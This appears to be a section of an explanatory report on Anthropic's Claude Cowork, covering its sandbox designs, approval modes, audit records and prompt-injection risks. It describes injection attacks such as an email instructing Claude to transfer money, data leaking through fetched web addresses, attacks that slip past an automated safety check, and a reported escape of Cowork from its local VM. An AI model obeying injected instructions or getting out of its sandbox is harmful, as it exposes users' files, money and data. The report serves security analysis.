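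### What the figures can't show about quality

The sample doesn't record whether people kept Claude's work, corrected it or threw it away. A session in which Claude produced an excellent report and one in which it invented half the numbers would both count as business operations. Anthropic suggests that a lawyer might leave formatting to Cowork and spend more time on legal judgement. That is plausible, but session data can't show what people did with the time they saved, or whether checking Claude's work used it up.

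Measuring quality would take a different kind of study. Researchers could give Cowork and experienced office workers the same tasks and have graders mark the results without knowing who produced them. They would also need to time the checking and correcting.

Customer testimonials are weak evidence of how well Claude performs, partly because Anthropic chose which customers to quote. In the company's October announcement, Paul Simpson, the chief financial officer of LifeMoves, reported that Claude had gone through stacks of county, state and federal budgets after less than ten minutes of prompting. He thought the resulting report would have taken his team weeks, and said it would shape the organisation's strategic plan and next budget. An error in how Claude traced the funding could therefore affect that budget, but Simpson's statement doesn't mention how his team checked the report.

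### Adoption and revenue in Anthropic's October filing

In its 26 October filing to go public, Anthropic states that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point", according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. This is a fairly low bar, because Claude Code started out in a terminal, whereas Cowork came with an app that subscribers could already use for chat and suited far more workers. The comparison also doesn't include user numbers for either product.

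According to Rijo's article, employers pay Anthropic less than $75 a month on average for each enterprise user who doesn't write code. That average includes people who only ask Claude occasional questions as well as those who give it long tasks, so it doesn't show how much employers pay for heavy Cowork users.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That total doesn't measure Cowork's success, since it also includes Claude Code and the fees that developers pay to use Anthropic's models. Cowork has no separate price. It comes with a subscription that also pays for chat, so any figure for its revenue would depend on how Anthropic divided subscription payments, such as a Pro subscriber's $20.

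The merger will probably make Cowork's use harder to measure. In its June report on the use of its models, Anthropic (2026) already grouped chat and Cowork together as "Claude conversations". Once a conversation can turn from one into the other, any count of Cowork users will depend on how a Cowork task is defined.

### Competing products

On launch day Willison expected OpenAI and Google to release similar products. He was right about OpenAI, which had introduced ChatGPT Work by September, a program Vaughan-Nichols calls similar. For Google, Vaughan-Nichols points to the company's AI assistant, Gemini, in its set of office programs, Google Workspace. This only partly supports the forecast, because an assistant inside an office program doesn't necessarily have the ability to take on a long task and return finished files.

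OpenAI may also combine more of its tools than Anthropic, whose merger leaves programming out. Wheatley reported that OpenAI was believed to be planning a "superapp" that would join ChatGPT with its programming agent Codex, and possibly its browser Atlas. Wheatley thinks a single app would encourage people to spend more time in one company's product and would appeal to businesses that want to keep their employees' use of AI in one place.

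Microsoft both competes with Anthropic and offers Claude to its customers. Its own assistant, Copilot, is built into Microsoft 365, and the company was OpenAI's main partner for years. But in February VentureBeat described Microsoft as embracing Anthropic. According to Cowork's product page, companies can use Claude through the cloud services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft and Google can therefore earn money when a customer chooses Claude over their own assistants.

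Claude also competes with office programs while depending on them. A user can write a document in Claude Docs, but may then export it to Word or Google Docs because their colleagues work there. For now, this gives customers a reason to keep paying for both Claude and office software.

Salesforce, one of the companies whose shares fell in the week of Cowork's launch, has also made its service available through Claude. On 15 September Anthropic released a test version of a plugin that brings a salesperson's accounts and possible deals into Claude, with 37 ready-made skills for jobs such as preparing for a call or sending a forecast. An employee could use it to do much of their Salesforce work without opening Salesforce. During the test, an organisation needs Salesforce's approval to use the plugin.

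## How the controls changed as Cowork moved to the cloud

Anthropic ran Cowork in three ways during 2026. In January, the agent and its commands ran in a virtual machine (VM) on the user's Mac. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the VM but kept running its commands inside it, and in July it began moving whole sessions to its own servers. Over the same months, it changed how often Claude had to ask before acting and gave companies better records of what Claude had done.

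### Three designs

| | January: everything in a VM | Later: agent on the computer, code in a VM | Cloud: default for new Pro, Max and Ultra tasks from 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a mistake could reach | Connected folders and services | Connected folders and services, plus anything that add-on programs on the computer can reach | Files and services linked to the user's Claude account, plus connected folders while the desktop app is open |
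| Where Cowork processes files | On the Mac, except for text the model reads | On the computer, except for text the model reads | On Anthropic's servers |
| When the computer is off | Work stops | Work stops, and the session may end | Work continues without the local files |

In the second design, Claude reads and writes the files in a connected folder directly on the computer, so it can still work with files and web pages if the VM fails to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, as it stood in June, companies that had joined during the research preview were still using the January design, and Anthropic was moving them to the second.

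Anthropic considered the effect on security minimal because the VM still limited any code Claude ran. But the protection for files changed. In the January design, a tax folder that the user hadn't connected did not exist inside the VM, so Claude could not open it. In the second design, the agent and the folder are on the same computer, and the app has to refuse the request. A bug in that check could expose files that the January design made inaccessible.

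Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. These are add-on programs that give Claude tools, such as access to a database on the same computer. They have the same permissions as any other program the user runs, so a badly written one can do damage outside the connected folder.

In the cloud design, Anthropic creates a new sandbox on its servers for each session and destroys it when the session ends. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes two limits on the sandbox. Its traffic passes through an outside checkpoint that code in the sandbox can't change. It also never holds the login details for the user's connectors, because other Anthropic servers make the calls to the connectors. A hijacked program in the sandbox therefore can't steal the login details for the user's email account, though Claude can still send an email through the connector.

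When a cloud session needs a file on the user's computer, it requests the file through the desktop app, which checks whether the user has connected that folder. If so, Claude can read, change and delete files there much as it could before. The move to the cloud would not by itself have protected the Davidov family's photos, because Cowork was supposed to work in the folder that held them.

Since 4 September, users have also been able to connect their whole home folder or an entire drive, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, a company that sells AI security. Cowork still blocks access to a few especially sensitive items, such as the keys programmers use to log in to servers.

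The cloud makes more difference to privacy. In all three designs, any text the model reads goes to Anthropic. But suppose a user wants the total of a spreadsheet with 50,000 payments. In either local design, Claude can write a program that adds them up in the VM, and only the program's output, perhaps a single number, goes to the model. In a cloud session, the program runs on Anthropic's servers, so the payments must go there too. Anthropic doesn't train its models on Team and Enterprise customers' data by default. According to Harmonic Security, whether it trains on individuals' data depends on an account setting.

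Some users can still choose where their tasks run. Tasks that individuals started on their own computers before 6 October continue to run there. The cloud is the default for Team customers but not for Enterprise customers, and both can change the setting. Anyone with the merged version of chat and Cowork has no local option, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Cloud sessions discard any working files that Claude doesn't give the user, so a user who wants to keep, for example, a program that added up payments has to ask for it.

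### Tools that read and tools that write

Anthropic divides Claude's tools into read tools, which let Claude see something, such as an inbox or a screenshot, and write tools, which let it do something, such as create a calendar invitation, delete a file, run a command or click a button. Write tools carry more risk because they change things, so Cowork puts more checks on them.

The distinction also helps explain prompt injection. An attack can succeed only if Claude reads content that an outsider could have written and is able to do something that harms the user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of their emails, and one of the emails tells Claude to transfer $1,000 to the sender's account. This attack fails if Claude can't make payments. It also fails if Claude reads only files the user wrote, because the attacker then has no way to deliver the instruction.

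A user can often remove one of the two conditions, outside content or the power to act, without losing much. Someone who wants a summary of the day's email can block the connector's sending tool and still get one. This is much harder for someone who wants Claude to answer the email, because that job needs both.

Anthropic claims only that removing one condition makes an attack "more difficult". An attacker who can't make Claude take actions may still get it to write a misleading summary, and the user may act on that. Some read tools can also send information out. When Claude fetches a web page, the address it requests could contain a stolen account number, which the website's owner would see. Anthropic limits this by letting Claude fetch only search results and addresses the user has shared. The limit matters because a company's list of permitted internet addresses doesn't apply to web searches,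 web fetching or connectors.

### Manual, Auto and Skip

Cowork has three approval modes, which Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes in detail:

- In Manual mode, Claude stops before an action and the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny".
- In Auto mode, an automated check reviews actions first, looking for signs of prompt injection or of data leaving the user's control. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step.
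- In Skip mode, Claude acts without asking and nothing reviews its actions.

Users can also set a rule for each tool in a connector, which works together with the mode. For example, a user might always allow the tool that searches their email but approve each message before Claude sends it.

| Rule for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
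| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Never runs | Never runs | Never runs |

The modes differ most in the second row. The first row means that a user who chose "Always allow" months ago to get rid of a prompt has also, perhaps without realizing it, switched off most of Auto mode's checking for that tool. "Always ask" covers only one tool, so if another tool can get at the same information, Claude may use that one without asking.

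The prompt before permanent deletions appears in every mode, even Skip, with the exception for computer use.

Anthropic began making Auto the default for new conversations on the Pro, Max and Team plans at the end of October. Enterprise customers still start in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel. Anyone who had last chosen Manual keeps it.

This system works less well for scheduled tasks because nobody is there to respond. A task that needs an "Always ask" tool may wait for the user or finish without using the tool. When these tasks ran on the user's computer, shutting the laptop stopped them. In the cloud they keep running after the laptop is shut. If an attacker gets Claude to create or alter one, it could repeat the harm each time it runs until somebody notices. Anthropic advises against scheduling anything that handles sensitive files, sends messages or makes purchases, which rules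 out some of the most useful things to schedule.

### How often people approve

Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code but not for Cowork. In May it reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, and by August the rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, so they did object when the question seemed worth reading.

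Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tested attention more directly. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study was about approvals. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

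Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused only 6 of the commands that the check let through. Having a person review every command as well would therefore have raised the total blocked to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

The result is good evidence that a tired person is a poor safeguard, but it may exaggerate the advantage of Auto mode in Cowork. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They were also judging terminal commands, whereas an office worker asked whether Claude may send an email to a particular client understands the question and is much more likely to notice if the client is the wrong one.

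Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the automated check with attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 7 per cent of them, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends Manual mode when a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Why control of the screen has no sandbox

Computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen, has no sandbox because it is meant to operate the user's existing apps with the user's own data and logins. An old accounting program on an office PC, for example, isn't in Cowork's VM or on Anthropic's servers, so Claude has to use it on that PC.

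This removes a check that other tools have. When Claude asks to write a file, the desktop app can check whether the user has connected the folder, but when Claude clicks "Delete" in the accounting program, the program responds as it would if the user had clicked.

Cowork asks for permission before Claude uses each app, and Anthropic advises users to block banking and health apps. But permission covers the whole app rather than each action Claude takes in it. If Claude clicks a link in an approved app, the link opens even if it leads to an app the user hasn't approved.

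Screenshots add to the risk, since Claude reads whatever is visible, including text from strangers, and can act on it immediately. VentureBeat reported that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic released in February, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With the safeguards, attackers who could make 200 attempts still got through in 57.1 per cent of cases.

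### Where the 1 per cent came from

Articles about Cowork's security have repeated a claim that about 1 per cent of prompt injections succeed. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, attributed the figure to Anthropic and argued that, at that rate, an attack was statistically certain to succeed over thousands of sessions a day. Borah works for Akto, which sells protection against such attacks.

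The figure describes the Chrome extension running on Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic published it before Cowork existed. Anthropic had built an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and could make 100 attempts in each test environment. Of these attacks, 8 per cent succeeded with no safeguards around the model and 1.4 per cent succeeded with the new safeguards, a rate Anthropic rounded to 1 per cent in the text. The smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, at 2.4 per cent.

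The 1 per cent rate is also a share of attacks, and most sessions contain no attack. If a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and five of them include a malicious document, that rate means about one successful attack every 20 days. Borah's argument applies the rate to every session, which would give 100 a day.

A determined attacker can try many times, though. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. At the measured rate of 1.4 per cent, it is about 76 per cent.

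Real attempts aren't independent. In a different and harder test by the security company Gray Swan, a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 tries. The measured figure was 63 per cent (the match with the last paragraph's figure is a coincidence). Some situations seem much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

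The figures for newer models are much lower:

| Test | Model | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer test, no safeguards | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | Harmonic Security |
| Anthropic's newer test, no safeguards | Opus 5 | 3.8% | Harmonic Security |
| Anthropic's newer test, with safeguards | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | 0% | Harmonic Security |
| Anthropic's newer test, with safeguards | Fable 5 | 0.3% | Harmonic Security |
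| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude Code in Auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 | Anthropic |

Anthropic warns that its newer test can't be compared with the one from 2025, because the attacks are different. The two rows without safeguards are comparable, and they show that the model itself has become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the Gray Swan figure for Opus 4.8 as 5.5 per cent.

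Attacks that never succeeded in the test might still succeed sometimes. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing happens in *n* independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*, which is about 0.4 per cent for 720 trials. But Trajectory Labs, which ran the test for Anthropic, used 72 scenarios and repeated each one ten times. If the repeats added little information, the limit is closer to 3 divided by 72, or about 4 per cent. The attacks had also been tuned to work on the older Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them to the newer models would probably do better.

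Outside testers still find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor, which also published the January attack on Cowork, sells security monitoring, so it benefits from reporting successful attacks. Anthropic also has an interest in test results that show none.

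### The July report of an escape from the VM

On 23 July the security company Accomplish AI reported that Cowork could break out of its local VM and read and write files across the user's Mac.

Accounts of Anthropic's response conflict. According to TNW's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not fix the flaw directly. The next version of Cowork avoided the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, but people who kept running it locally remained exposed unless they tightened their settings. 9to5Mac's *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, gain full access to all files* quotes a description of the flaw as patched but warns that some users were still at risk. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files*, an AI-written summary, says Anthropic addressed the issue but gives no details.

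TNW's account is the most specific, and the others are consistent with it if "patched" refers to the new default. Most likely, Anthropic greatly reduced the number of people exposed but did not fix the local version at the time. If it still hasn't, the remaining risk falls partly on Enterprise customers with Macs, who run Cowork locally unless they switch the cloud on. Some of them presumably chose to run it locally for safety.

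### What companies can see

In June, Anthropic's usual records for companies did not cover Cowork. Anthropic confirmed that Cowork's activity did not appear in data exports or in the audit logs, which list events such as sign-ins. It was also missing from the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software retrieve records. If a salary list had leaked, an administrator couldn't have used any of these to find out whether Claude had opened it.

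Companies' one alternative was to have Cowork send a stream of events to their own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for such data. The stream covers the tools Claude used, the files it opened and what the user approved. Anthropic cautions that the stream doesn't replace audit logging for legal purposes.

The Compliance API has covered Cowork for Enterprise customers since 26 August, according to Harmonic Security. Borah's 8 July article described Cowork as excluded, which was correct at the time. Administrators can retrieve the user's requests, Claude's replies, the tools it used and the text of files it read. The records leave out images and PDFs. By default, they include only the first 10,000 bytes of each tool result, roughly 10,000 characters of English, so a long contract appears only in part.

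Anthropic collects these records on its servers as requests reach the model, even when the session runs on an employee's computer. The records therefore omit anything that never reaches the model. If Claude runs a program that changes 300 files and prints only the word "done", the record will contain the program and that word but may not list any of the files.

In September, the audit log still had no Cowork events, and Team customers could use OpenTelemetry but not the Compliance API. The API's activity feed begins when a company first switches the API on, so a company that waits until after an incident won't find the incident in the feed. Security software on employees' computers, which already couldn't monitor activity inside the VM, can't monitor cloud sessions either.

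A company's administrators can also turn off cloud sessions or Auto mode. Claude has to ask again in each task before it uses a connector to change anything, unless administrators relax that rule. American organisations that handle health records have to run Cowork on their own computers if they want their health-data agreement with Anthropic to cover it.

These controls and records cover only the company's own Claude accounts, not a personal account that an employee signs in to on the same laptop. Enterprise customers can block personal accounts on their network, but Team customers have no such setting.
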